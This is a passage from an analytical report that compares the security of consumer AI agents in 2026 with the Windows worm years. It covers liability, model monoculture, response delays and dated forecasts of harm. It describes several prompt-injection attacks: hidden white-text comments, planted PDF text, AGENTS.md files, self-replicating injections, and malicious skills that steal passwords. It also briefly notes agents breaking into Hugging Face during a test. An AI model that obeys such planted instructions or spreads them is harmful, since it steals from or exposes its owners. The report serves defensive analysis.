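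American law on money lost through an agent is also unsettled. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect disputes that will test existing consumer protection law. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), regulators have reportedly begun to examine how banks assign liability for agents. If regulators required banks to refund such losses, banks would have a much stronger reason to identify the agents acting on their customers' instructions.

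California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Those agents were not consumer products, so a ruling would affect how companies test their models more directly than it would affect who pays when a consumer's agent is hijacked.

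## Where the two periods match and where they differ

Martens (2026) recalls in *We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming* that speakers at the 2025 Black Hat security conference joked that AI had brought back the hacking of the 1990s. Some writers compare agents with early Windows because a stranger can get either to act against its owner. Others expect AI to bring back worm epidemics in ordinary software by finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

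### Who draws the comparison

Second Thoughts starts with Windows 95, which had to run programs written for its predecessor, MS-DOS. Those programs assumed they could change any file, and removing that access would have broken thousands of them. So Microsoft and the anti-virus companies blocked individual tricks while virus writers found new ones. Microsoft eventually moved its customers to a different system, Windows NT, but the move took until Windows XP became common in the 2000s. Agents are flexible and insecure for much the same reason. But engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, while nobody knows how to design a secure language model, even in principle.

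Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* goes back further, to early PC processors that kept code and data in one memory and let any instruction overwrite anything. It predicts that agents will repeat the whole history of computer security in a shorter time. Agents meet the conditions for a worm, except that too few of them are connected to one another so far.

Healey's version is about computers in general. He distinguishes attacks that exploit widespread flaws from those that deceive a particular victim. Flaws dominated until about 2004, and deception became more important after Microsoft improved Windows and professional criminals and spies arrived. Healey expects flaws to dominate again for some years because AI finds them faster than organisations patch them. He thinks safer programs could replace the old software after this "cleansing forest fire".

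Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, also expects worms to return, this time to make money from ransoms or stolen keys to AI models. Lackey thinks the danger will push companies to install patches much faster, and calls the repetition good news. This optimism is partly commercial, since the essay appeared in the newsletter of a16z, an investment firm, and Lackey welcomes startups that sell faster patching.

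In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, Herring compared the situation to Blaster and began patching every machine daily. Four months later, Herring reported that the expected wave of breaches had not appeared in the company's own data or its customers', and called the episode "Right move, wrong-sized fear." This is evidence against Healey's forecast, but it covers only businesses with professional defenders over one summer and has little bearing on people who gave an agent their inbox.

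Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, rejects the idea that AI has begun a new era of attacks. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988, and that Slammer was faster still. The defences that work against fast attacks are old, and none of them needs AI. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his conclusions but objects that he accepted a security company's figures on how fast intruders move through a network while dismissing a figure from the same press release on how many of them use AI.

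David C raises the objection that matters most for consumer agents. He calls it "dangerous" to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because people who remember how programmers fixed SQL injection will expect a similar fix for prompt injection. Expecting agents to get their own Service Pack 2 because Windows did is the same mistake. David C accepts part of the comparison, however, since he fears another decade of breaches if developers build language models into everything before thinking about the risk.

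### Defaults, users and speed

Unsafe defaults are clearest in self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, which runs commands without asking. Browsers with built-in agents have a related problem. An ordinary browser keeps websites separate, so a page from one site can't read what another site shows its visitor. An agent that can read and act on every page removes much of that separation. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), Trail of Bits researchers planted text in a PDF and on a code-sharing site and got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

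That answer was harmless, but the same route can carry commands. Second Thoughts describes a test of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Researchers posted a Reddit comment in white text on a white background, so a person would not see it. When they asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent generated a temporary password for a simulated victim's account and passed it to the attacker.

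Hosted agents such as Muse and Dots start out safer than a Windows computer did in 2003. They can't reach an account until the owner connects it, whereas Blaster could infect a new PC with its default settings. Once the owner connects an inbox, the agent starts to resemble that PC, because it reads whatever strangers send there.

The argument about inexperienced users dates from the time of Blaster. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) wrote that computers were becoming more powerful while their spread to new people lowered the average user's skill. They did not blame users, who they said had no more need to be security experts than airline passengers have to be pilots. Most people who open a Muse account today have used email for years and heard many warnings about attachments. That experience helps less when an agent opens the messages, as in the demonstration with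 the resignation letter, where the owner did nothing careless. Experience still helps people decide which accounts to connect and which requests to approve.

Inexperience has also spread from users to builders. The creator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had AI write the app and, according to a researcher quoted by Fortune, did no security work on the database. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database. Fortune (2026) reported that it contained keys for 1.5 million agents and more than 35,000 email addresses. Wiz confirmed that it could alter live posts, so an attacker could have inserted instructions into the posts that agents read. In 2003, an unsafe product with that many users usually came from a large company that could be embarrassed into changing it.

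Agents spread faster than the internet did. Geer and colleagues put the growth in connected computers at 50 percent a year, or a doubling about every 20 months. The exposed OpenClaw instances that Censys counted in January 2026 went from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, doubling in under two days, and Muse gained 10 million accounts in six weeks. But agent use is still low. Muse accounts cover fewer than 3 percent of people in the US and Canada, while Windows made up 94 percent of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002, according to a figure Geer and colleagues cite. Hooked on Mnemonics' point about density probably explains why no worm has spread among agents.

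### Monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* appeared six weeks after Blaster. It argued that a spare computer protects against random faults, but protects against a worm only if it is a different kind of computer, because a spare with the same flaw fails too. It said Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the paper but said the views were the authors' alone. Geer, a co-author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the paper came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

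Several replies concerned cost. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft because it is cheaper to run them that way, rather than buying many types in case a design fault grounds one. Marcus Ranum, a security expert, called the whole concept "ridiculous" in a post archived on SecLists, and said that administering varied systems was enormously expensive. Geer did not dispute the expense. In the debate *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he said that avoiding a monoculture was "neither cheap nor easy".

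Other critics doubted that diversity would work. An analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 CERT advisories involved Linux or other open-source products. Advisories count known flaws, not infected machines, so this doesn't show that Linux users suffered as much. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list's *Diversity as defense* pointed out, more convincingly, that Code Red did its damage even though Microsoft's software ran on only 23 or 24 percent of web servers.

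The growth equation shows why moderate diversity does little against a worm like Code Red. If half as many machines had run the flawed software, each copy would have found victims half as fast. Infections would have doubled every 46 minutes instead of every 23, and the worm would have finished in about 13 hours instead of 7, still before the end of the day.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argued that the 2003 case against software monoculture, which he had helped to write, had three flaws. First, Windows computers were never as alike as potatoes of one variety, because they had different patches, firewalls and anti-virus programs. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion. Second, running different systems takes more expertise, so one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that amateurs run. Third, two systems are only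 slightly safer than one, since natural populations are protected by having very many variants. The Storm example is weaker than it looks because Storm mostly needed people to open something, whereas Slammer infected nearly every machine that had its flaw.

In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack written for one copy might fail on another. This would add variety without a rival product. CIO Insight reported that Geer felt "total vindication".

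Agents have a monoculture of models. Researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other universities catalogued 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that most run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The accompanying paper, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, says "nearly all", which seems slightly too strong because Chinese developers, who made 5 of the 30, run their own models. Different companies' models may also fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, and so might share weaknesses.

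Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure this. They count the smallest number of distinct attacks, k, that together break a chosen share of a group of M models, and divide:

systemic robustness = k / M

The score is the number of attacks needed to break a target number of models, divided by the total number of models. If the target is 17 of 20 models, the score is 0.05 when one attack breaks all 17 and 0.85 when each needs its own attack. The researchers trained 20 varied handwritten-digit recognition programs on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" model. Afterwards, far fewer attacks were enough to fool 85 percent of the programs. Each program was about as easy to fool as before, so testing them separately would have missed the change. Groups of language models trained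 on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also scored lower than the groups they came from.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assumed that attackers could see inside the models, which a stranger attacking Muse or Dots cannot do. Some attacks in the competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues worked on Alibaba's model but not on any closed model, so differences between companies' models still give some protection.

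A mix of models could protect agents more than a mix of software protected computers from Code Red. Each copy of a network worm found many victims, so halving that number only delayed the worm. Each copy of a self-replicating prompt injection would probably find only a few. If an infected agent would infect 1.5 others when all agents run the same model, but the text works on only one of two equally common models, the average falls to 0.75 and the attack dies out.

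Malware that carries its own language model depends much less on a monoculture. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers built such a worm and ran it 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines. In a week without human help, it broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on average. It also used newly published warnings about flaws to work out how to exploit them.

### Who pays and who profits

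Martens argues that the security industry is repeating the 1990s because the incentives are the same. A company gains at once from releasing a product early, while the costs of a breach are spread among customers, shareholders and others. Martens has a commercial interest in this argument because his company, Upwind, sells security software, but Anderson described the same incentives in 2001. Buyers still cannot easily recognise a safer product. The AI Agent Index found no published results from the makers' own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Makers may have tested more than they published, but customers cannot use unpublished results to compare agents.

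Responsibility is also harder to assign than it was for Windows. One company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the service the agent uses, and the AI Agent Index concludes that no single company is clearly responsible.

Owners of AI agents, however, have more at stake. A hijacked PC mostly sent spam to strangers, so its owner had little reason to clean it, but a hijacked agent can empty its owner's account. People who could lose their savings have more reason to ask for safeguards, and the banks' restrictions suggest that someone in the payment chain expects to cover some of the losses.

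Attackers can make money from agents right away. Healey notes that most early intruders wanted fun or status because there was no easy way to profit. More than four years passed between Melissa and the Sobig worms that installed proxies useful to spammers. The thieves on ClawHub were stealing passwords and cryptocurrency within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. Second Thoughts wrote in 2025 that there was little profit yet in attacking agents, but that was out of date within a few months.

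Criminals who earn money from hijacked machines usually prefer quiet methods, as the spam business showed, so faster profit does not make an epidemic more likely. A thief who can steal through a malicious skill gains little from a prompt injection that spreads to thousands of agents and makes the news. The agent period is therefore more like 2003–2005, when infected computers became a business, than 1999–2003.

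### What defenders have now

A company that hosts its agents can change all of them at once. Even in 2008, when automatic updates were common, owners took weeks to patch half of their machines against Conficker. OpenClaw is closer to a 2003 PC, because each owner has to install the fixes. Central control also means that one mistake reaches everyone, as happened with the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. Muse and Dots fit Schneier's advice for a monoculture, borrowed from Mark Twain, which was to put all the eggs in one basket and guard it.

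Hosts can also see what their agents do, whereas Comcast had to infer from the volume of mail that a customer's computer was infected. Privacy protections can reduce this advantage. Meta plans a version of Muse in which even the company could not read users' content. This would protect owners from Meta but take away much of its ability to notice an attack.

Attackers and defenders both have AI. Healey writes that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen from 10 months to 3 hours in five years, while organisations need 243 days on average to patch. The 10 months is an average that includes flaws attackers were slow to use, and some attackers were already fast in 2003, when Blaster arrived 26 days after its flaw was disclosed. Defenders have tools such as GPT-Red, but Healey expects the benefits to go mainly to the best-funded organisations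 and the customers of large AI companies and platforms. Home routers and baby monitors would usually be left out. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* (2026) argues that both sides often use the same model, so the advantage goes to whoever has better data and stricter limits on what their automated systems may touch.

Lawmakers have also acted earlier on AI than they did on worms. When Melissa spread, American law could punish its author but let software makers disclaim liability in their licences. Halstead and Righetti list several AI laws already in place. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the leading developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act requires tests of the most powerful models. None of these laws was written for attacks that hijack a user's inbox. The European rules on defective products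 and secure defaults come closer to covering such attacks.

### How long each response took

The table shows the delay from a first mass incident to each kind of response. For the worm years, that incident is either Melissa or Blaster. For agents, it is ClawHavoc, the campaign of malicious skills that Koi exposed in early February 2026.

| Response | After Melissa, March 1999 | After Blaster, August 2003 | After ClawHavoc, February 2026 |
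|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor fix | 2 years 10 months (Microsoft's security drive, January 2002) | Patch came 26 days before the worm | About a week (scanner for skills) |
| Safer defaults | 5 years 5 months (Service Pack 2, August 2004) | 12 months | 2 months for blocking add-ons that fail a scan; sandbox still off |
| Intermediaries act | 5 years 3 months (Comcast restricts port 25, June 2004) | 10 months | 8 months (JPMorgan says it blocks agents, October 2026) |
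| Law | 4 years 9 months (CAN-SPAM, January 2004) | Under 5 months | None in response after 10 months |

The delays depend heavily on the starting point. Microsoft changed its defaults more than five years after Melissa but only one year after Blaster, the first of these worms to reach ordinary homes through a flaw in Windows itself. The delays also depend on which response is counted. Other internet providers had blocked port 25 long before Comcast did, and the Philippines passed its computer crime law a month after ILOVEYOU. CAN-SPAM became law soon after Blaster, but Congress wrote it to address spam.

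Responses to attacks on agents look several times faster than the responses to Melissa, but part of the difference may come from comparing unlike events. Melissa reached 100,000 computers in a weekend, while nobody has counted ClawHavoc's victims, so the delay after ClawHavoc may be measured from a warning instead of a disaster. The banks acted without any epidemic to respond to. Some responses also haven't happened yet, so their delays are still growing.

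Microsoft took 12 months after Blaster to release Service Pack 2, which improved the firewall XP already had and turned it on by default. OpenClaw's developers could also turn on their sandbox by default, though this would make the agent less convenient to use. Vendors have no similar protection against prompt injection itself that they could turn on without losing much of what makes agents useful, so the delays of the worm years are a poor guide to how long a fix for prompt injection will take.

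## 2027–2030: Forecasts of harm and of correction

Researchers and executives also made forecasts during the worm years about what attackers would be able to do, how bad an attack could get and, in one famous case, when the problem would end. Enough time has passed to check these forecasts.

### How the forecasts of the worm years turned out

In 2002 Staniford and colleagues, who had fitted the growth equation to Code Red, studied how much faster a worm could spread. A worm spends most of its time infecting its first 10,000 machines, and near the end its copies mostly hit machines that already have it. An attacker could remove the slow start by collecting a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims in advance. To avoid repeats, all copies could work through the internet's addresses in the same scrambled order. A copy that met an infected machine would jump to a new place in the order, because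 another copy was already working ahead of it. In a simulation, a worm with both improvements that made 100 attempts a second infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. The researchers called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's 15 minutes of fame.

Slammer appeared within months and reached 90 percent of its victims in 10 minutes or less. The forecast was right about the speed but wrong about the method, because Slammer used neither improvement and instead made about 4,000 attempts a second. Bradner (2003), in *Doing better than Andy*, recalled some scepticism about the paper and judged its estimate too conservative. Bradner also concluded that nobody could react in time to such a worm, so everyone depended on Microsoft to write better code and offer updates that people trusted. That described the eventual remedy quite well, 18 months before Service Pack 2.

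Other forecasts of what attackers could do did not come true. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues wrote that fast worms should be considered "a standard tool in the arsenal of an attacker", but no later worm on Johansmeyer's list was nearly as fast. The 2002 paper had also described a flash worm, which would start with a list of every vulnerable server and infect three million of them in under 30 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) found that such a worm could infect 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, according to the summary quoted in a blog post, *The math behind Flash Worms*. Nobody is known to have released one. An attacker had little to gain from the extra speed, because a worm that spread in ten minutes was already too fast for people to respond to.

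A third idea from 2002 was a worm that spread slowly along ordinary traffic, such as between people who used the same file-sharing program. Staniford and colleagues thought it could take over 10 million computers without anyone noticing unusual connections. None of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list spread mainly this way. This idea is the closest precursor of the self-replicating prompt injection, which also travels in messages that people would send anyway. These cases suggest that a technically sound forecast of an attack can come true very soon, but only if the attack gives someone an advantage over simpler attacks.

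Worst-case estimates have a poorer record as predictions. In June 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) described a paper in which Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson imagined the worst plausible worm attack on the United States through common Windows services. They wanted to show how seriously society should take the threat, and called their calculation crude. *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004) gave the paper's range as $52 billion to $103 billion and objected that many people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year, so a worm might add less cost than it seemed.

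In 2019 the insurer Lloyd's published scenarios in which a worm that forwarded itself by email caused losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. No worm has caused losses that large by any careful estimate, and NotPetya, the worst, cost about $10 billion. A worst case needs an attacker who has a flaw in widely used software, the skill to exploit it and a wish to destroy. Whoever wrote Slammer had an excellent flaw but gave the worm no destructive code, while the makers of NotPetya wanted destruction but aimed it at one country. Worst-case figures are useful as ceilings, but they are hard to check because even estimates of past losses are disputed, such as mi2g's estimate that Sobig caused tens of billions of dollars in losses in 2003.

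Bill Gates made the best-known forecast of a correction in January 2004, when he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," according to CBS News' *Gates*. He described three methods. A sender might have to solve a puzzle only a person could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that took little computing for a few messages but a lot for millions. The third method, which he expected to win in the long run, let recipients charge strangers for unwanted messages. A Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* softened the promise, saying spam would be "almost an afterthought". The same article reported that spam had risen to about 60 percent of email, from 58 percent in December.

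Spam had not gone away when the two years were up, as CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* noted. The November blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) argued that spam had got worse and that botnets had made checks on senders' addresses and identities almost irrelevant. Botnets would also have undermined Gates's other methods, since a hijacked home computer could have done the calculations and its owner might have received the bill. *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) still described spam as a nuisance to companies and consumers.

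*Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008), another blog post, disagreed. The blogger's Gmail account had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days, let none through and lost no real messages. One inbox is weak evidence, but it shows that whether Gates was right depends on how the spam problem is measured. Four years after his promise, spam was nearly solved for people with good filters, through a rival's product, but not for the internet as a whole. A forecast of a correction therefore has to specify which harm is expected to fall, and the date a vendor promises for fixing its own product should be treated with some skepticism.

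### Published forecasts about AI

The most detailed current forecast concerns worms in ordinary software. Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. They asked what would happen if anyone could download an AI model without safeguards that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is an attack program that spreads without anyone clicking, runs with high privileges on a remote machine, and works on software with more than 10 million installations.

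| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026, without this ability | about 12% | 5% |
| The same chance, with this ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected worm damage in 2026, without | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected worm damage in 2026, with | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| Year when AI reaches this ability | 2031 | 2029 |

The first row follows from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report, 3.5-fold for experts and threefold for superforecasters. The dates in the last row come from their summary, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 instead.

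The history of worms is one way to check the forecasts. Two worms since 2009 have caused at least $1 billion in damage, which Halstead and Righetti convert to a 13 percent chance per year. Only one of them, NotPetya, caused about $10 billion in damage, so the yearly chance of a worm that damaging is about 6 percent, closer to the superforecasters' 5 percent than to the experts' 12 percent. Both worms used tools from the same leak, so they may not be independent events, and the 13 percent may be too high. Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage estimates implausible because they are about ten times what the record suggests.

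The survey's dates are also outdated because the respondents answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. An earlier model, given flaws in the Firefox browser, had written two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos wrote 181. Halstead and Righetti now call the dates conservative. None of the exploits Anthropic published met all the criteria, since the nearest one attacked FreeBSD, an operating system on far fewer than 10 million machines. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version of such a model, without safeguards, would already be enough.

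Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to peak between two weeks and three months after a more capable model comes out. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and the writing of both exploits and patches, but does much less to speed up installation. Between 2008 and 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software, it now takes two weeks to three months for 90 percent of users to do so. After 6 to 12 months, defenders could gain the advantage as companies replace old programs with ones they have tested with AI before release.

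Experts also disagree about worms that carry their own language model. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, quotes Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit for AI security, as saying that the University of Toronto's laboratory worm was "bigger than Mythos". Jamieson O'Reilly, whose company tests its clients' defences by attacking them, called it a warning sign but pointed out that the test machines were deliberately vulnerable, while real companies monitor their networks. The worm also has to copy large model files between machines, which defenders could notice. O'Reilly expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller.

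*I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August 2026 by the security writer Miessler, is the forecast closest to consumer agents. Miessler suspects that attackers have spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and chat accounts, and are waiting until enough people have AI reading their messages. He expects enough people to have it by late 2026 or early 2027, when he also expects free models to match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. The attackers would then write injections that work on the leading models and make each agent export its owner's data and forward the message to the owner's contacts. Miessler gives no probability, but thinks something of this kind "will hit soon".

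The stored list of addresses plays the same role as the list of victims in the Warhol worm, and it makes the spreading less important. Suppose an attacker mails a million North American addresses, 2.6 percent of the owners have an agent reading their mail, and the injection works on 3.8 percent of those agents, the rate of OpenAI's "stronger" injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. That gives

1,000,000 × 0.026 × 0.038 ≈ 990

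hijacked agents without any copying from one to the next. The true number would be lower, because many people with a Muse account have not connected their email. But the mailing is cheap, since sending a million messages cost a little under $80 in 2008. A thief could repeat it every day with new wording.

Miessler also distinguishes a loud version of the attack, which publishes everything at once, from a quiet one that uses the stolen passwords. Everyone would change their passwords after the loud version, but the quiet one could go unnoticed for much longer. Criminals chose quiet methods after 2004, so of the two parts of Miessler's forecast, mass theft through injected email is more likely than the worm.

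Consultancies have published forecasts too, mostly about companies. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that a quarter of company breaches in 2028 will be traced to the abuse of AI agents. In April 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that 25 percent of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 percent in 2025. Nobody outside the companies can check either number. In August Gartner (2026) added that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents would use prompt injection or weak access controls. That forecast is likely to come true but not very informative, since most known attacks on agents already use one of the two.

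Forrester's *Predictions 2026* was easier to test. It forecast that a company's AI agents would cause a public breach in 2026 and that employees would be dismissed over it. The July break-in at Hugging Face roughly fits the forecast of a breach, although OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. There are no known dismissals.

### Nine forecasts for households

None of these published forecasts gives a date and a probability for harm to people who use consumer agents. The nine below are this report's own estimates, and their probabilities are judgments based on the worm years and the first eleven months of consumer agents. Each forecasts an event that outsiders could count or look up, because money losses have proved impossible to verify.

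| Event | By end of | Probability | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions make agents hand over money or passwords belonging to at least 100 owners in one campaign | 2028 | 55–75% | A bank, court, police force or agent company gives the number of victims |
| 2. One campaign of malicious skills compromises at least 10,000 owners | 2027 | 55–75% | Stolen logins or infected machines, not downloads |
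| 3. A self-replicating prompt injection passes through the agents of at least 1,000 owners | 2028 | 10–25% | A host or researcher finds the same instructions passing between real users |
| 3b. The same | 2030 | 30–55% | The same |
| 4. At least 1,000 hijacked agents send spam or phishing in one campaign | 2028 | 35–55% | A mail provider or security company counts the sending agents |
| 5. At least 1,000 OpenClaw control pages still have the names dropped in January 2026 | 2027 | 75–90% | Repeat Censys' search by page title |
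| 6. An agent's vendor makes a default stricter within a year of an incident with 10,000 victims | 2028 | 30–55% | Release notes before and after |
| 7. At least five of the ten largest US banks block outside agents or limit them to reading | 2027 | 70–85% | The banks' published terms |
| 8. A court or regulator makes an agent company or bank repay money lost through injected instructions | 2030 | 30–50% | A published judgment or order |
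| 9. The US or EU passes a law against hijacking agents by the end of 2029, and a year later no court has convicted anyone for the largest campaign | 2030 | 35–60% | The law and court records |

Several of the forecasts could come true or fail together, because a large theft would make stricter defaults, bank restrictions and a new law more likely.

### The harms

Theft through hidden instructions (forecast 1) has the simplest basis. Thieves were stealing passwords through ClawHub within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, and injection is an easier way to reach people who never install a skill. The security company Adversa demonstrated that the chatbot Grok could send a user's data to an attacker, with no confirmation or visible warning, after the user asked it to summarise an ordinary web page. Adversa told The Hacker News that it had tried the attack 20 times since June 2026 and succeeded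 in 40 percent of attempts, but it did not report any real victims. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes agents that ran malware because a text file called AGENTS.md led them to it.

The probability is no higher than 75 percent partly because the forecast requires someone to publish a count. Victims may never connect a theft to their agent, and the companies that could count the thefts have reasons to refund people quietly. Confirmation requests could also make purchases and transfers poor targets. In that case thieves would probably go for passwords and private documents, which an agent can leak without buying anything.

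Malicious skills (forecast 2) are already common. In 2026 Koi's count of them on ClawHub rose from 341 to 824 in about two weeks, and AIR's harmless fake skill reached 26,000 agents. A malicious skill that spread as widely would pass the forecast's threshold of 10,000. The main difference from the worm years is that a registry can delete a skill before more people install it, which nobody could do with an email attachment. Hosted agents may never allow skills from strangers. The forecast would then depend on OpenClaw and similar programs, which have fewer users, but those users give their agents more access.

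Self-replicating prompt injections (forecasts 3 and 3b) resemble Word macro viruses, which had existed for about four years before Melissa caused a mass epidemic by mailing itself. The Morris II experiment dates from 2024, so the same delay would put a mass epidemic of prompt injections in 2028. The early stage may already have started. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant copied hidden instructions from a source document into the new one it was drafting. Anyone who later used the new document with Copilot could pass the instructions on. Because people send the documents themselves, requiring agents to ask before they send email would not stop the spread.

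How quickly people adopt agents will matter more than how clever the attacks are. If the share of people with an agent doubled every year from 2.6 percent in October 2026, it would reach about 10 percent in October 2028 and 42 percent in October 2030. An infected agent that wrote to 50 contacts would then reach about 5 other agents in 2028 and 21 in 2030. To keep growing, the attack would have to succeed on about 19 percent of those agents in 2028 but only 5 percent in 2030. In experiments, attacks have succeeded on self-hosted agents far more than 5 percent of the time, but less often than that on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attack could keep growing with a lower success rate in 2030, the estimate for that year is more than twice the one for 2028.

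Defenders could prove this forecast wrong. OpenAI wrote in a September post, covered by CBINEWS, that it now trains future models on self-replicating injections and expects them to resist better. CBINEWS adds that such training might instead teach models to hide the copying. Cross relays advice from outside commentators to limit which agents may write or send anything. Hosts can also search for the same text across all their users' agents and delete it, which no one could do for Melissa. However, a vendor might make the harm worse by letting agents write to each other without asking, to arrange meetings or share shopping lists.

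Criminals have less incentive to send spam from hijacked agents (forecast 4) than they had to send it from hijacked PCs in 2003. Pharmacy spam earned Storm's operators less than $4 per million messages, assuming they were paid a commission, and an agent with access to a bank account is worth more as a way into the account. An agent's mail comes from its owner's real address, so it passes sender authentication and does not appear on block lists. That suits phishing aimed at the owner's friends better than bulk advertising. The exposed OpenClaw machines could also send spam like any other hijacked server, without using the AI. Mail providers, which have limited the number of messages per customer since the 2000s, would catch many of them. The chance that agents will send more than a tenth of the world's spam at any time by 2030 is much lower, probably under 5 percent.

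Forecast 5, that a tail of neglected agents will remain, is the safest of the nine. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, about 31,000 exposed instances still used the names Clawdbot or Moltbot. A year after Blaster, the highest daily count of infected addresses was about 4 percent of the original peak, and the same share of 31,000 is about 1,200. Website administrators left three in ten of the servers affected by the OpenSSL flaw vulnerable for more than three months, and that share would be about 9,300. Staniford and colleagues saw Code Red return every month and gain strength each time, rather than fade steadily, and they could not explain why.

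The agents could disappear faster than the worms did because many of them run on rented servers, which go offline when the owner stops paying. A neglected home computer in 2004 stayed online for as long as someone used it. Censys also has to search the same way each time for its counts to be comparable, since its rivals' methods gave totals up to 15 times as high.

### How the estimate for stricter defaults follows from the delays

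Three delays between a mass incident and a safer default are on record. It took Microsoft 65 months after Melissa and 12 months after Blaster, and OpenClaw's developers 2 months after ClawHavoc. Two of the three are no longer than a year. With so few cases, the raw share of two-thirds is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

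probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60%

The result depends on which cases count. Melissa could be excluded because it spread through attachments, and the main default that Microsoft changed in 2004 was the firewall, which would not have stopped it. Without Melissa, the rule gives 3/4, or 75 percent, from two successes in two cases. OpenClaw's sandbox was still off ten months after ClawHavoc. Counting Melissa and adding OpenClaw as a fourth case, a failure, gives 3/6, or 50 percent. The chance of a stricter default within a year of an incident is therefore about 50 to 75 percent.

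The incident also has to happen by the end of 2027 to leave a year before the end of 2028. Forecast 2 puts the chance of that at 55 to 75 percent. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives 0.50 × 0.55 ≈ 28 percent, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56 percent. These round to the range in the table. Including other kinds of incident would raise the estimate a little. The calculation also leaves out vendors that tighten their defaults without an incident, for example to meet the European rules on secure defaults due to apply from December 2027.

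The delays could be a poor guide to agents because vendors have no equivalent of the XP firewall to switch on against prompt injection. Willison (2025) quotes Bruce Schneier as saying in August 2025 that "we simply don't know" how to defend against such attacks. Vendors may respond to an incident by retraining the model without changing the settings, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Forecast 6 would then fail even if owners became safer.

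### The other corrections

Restrictions by banks (forecast 7) would require little change, since four large banks were already blocking or restricting agents by October 2026. Internet providers did the same with port 25, and few of them reversed the decision. Customers could push banks to reverse theirs, because an assistant that pays the bills is harder to give up than a port that hardly anyone used. Banks that allow agents might also win customers from those that don't, and a shared standard such as Poppy could let banks admit agents they recognise. For this forecast, a bank that admits only registered agents counts as restricting them if it blocks others.

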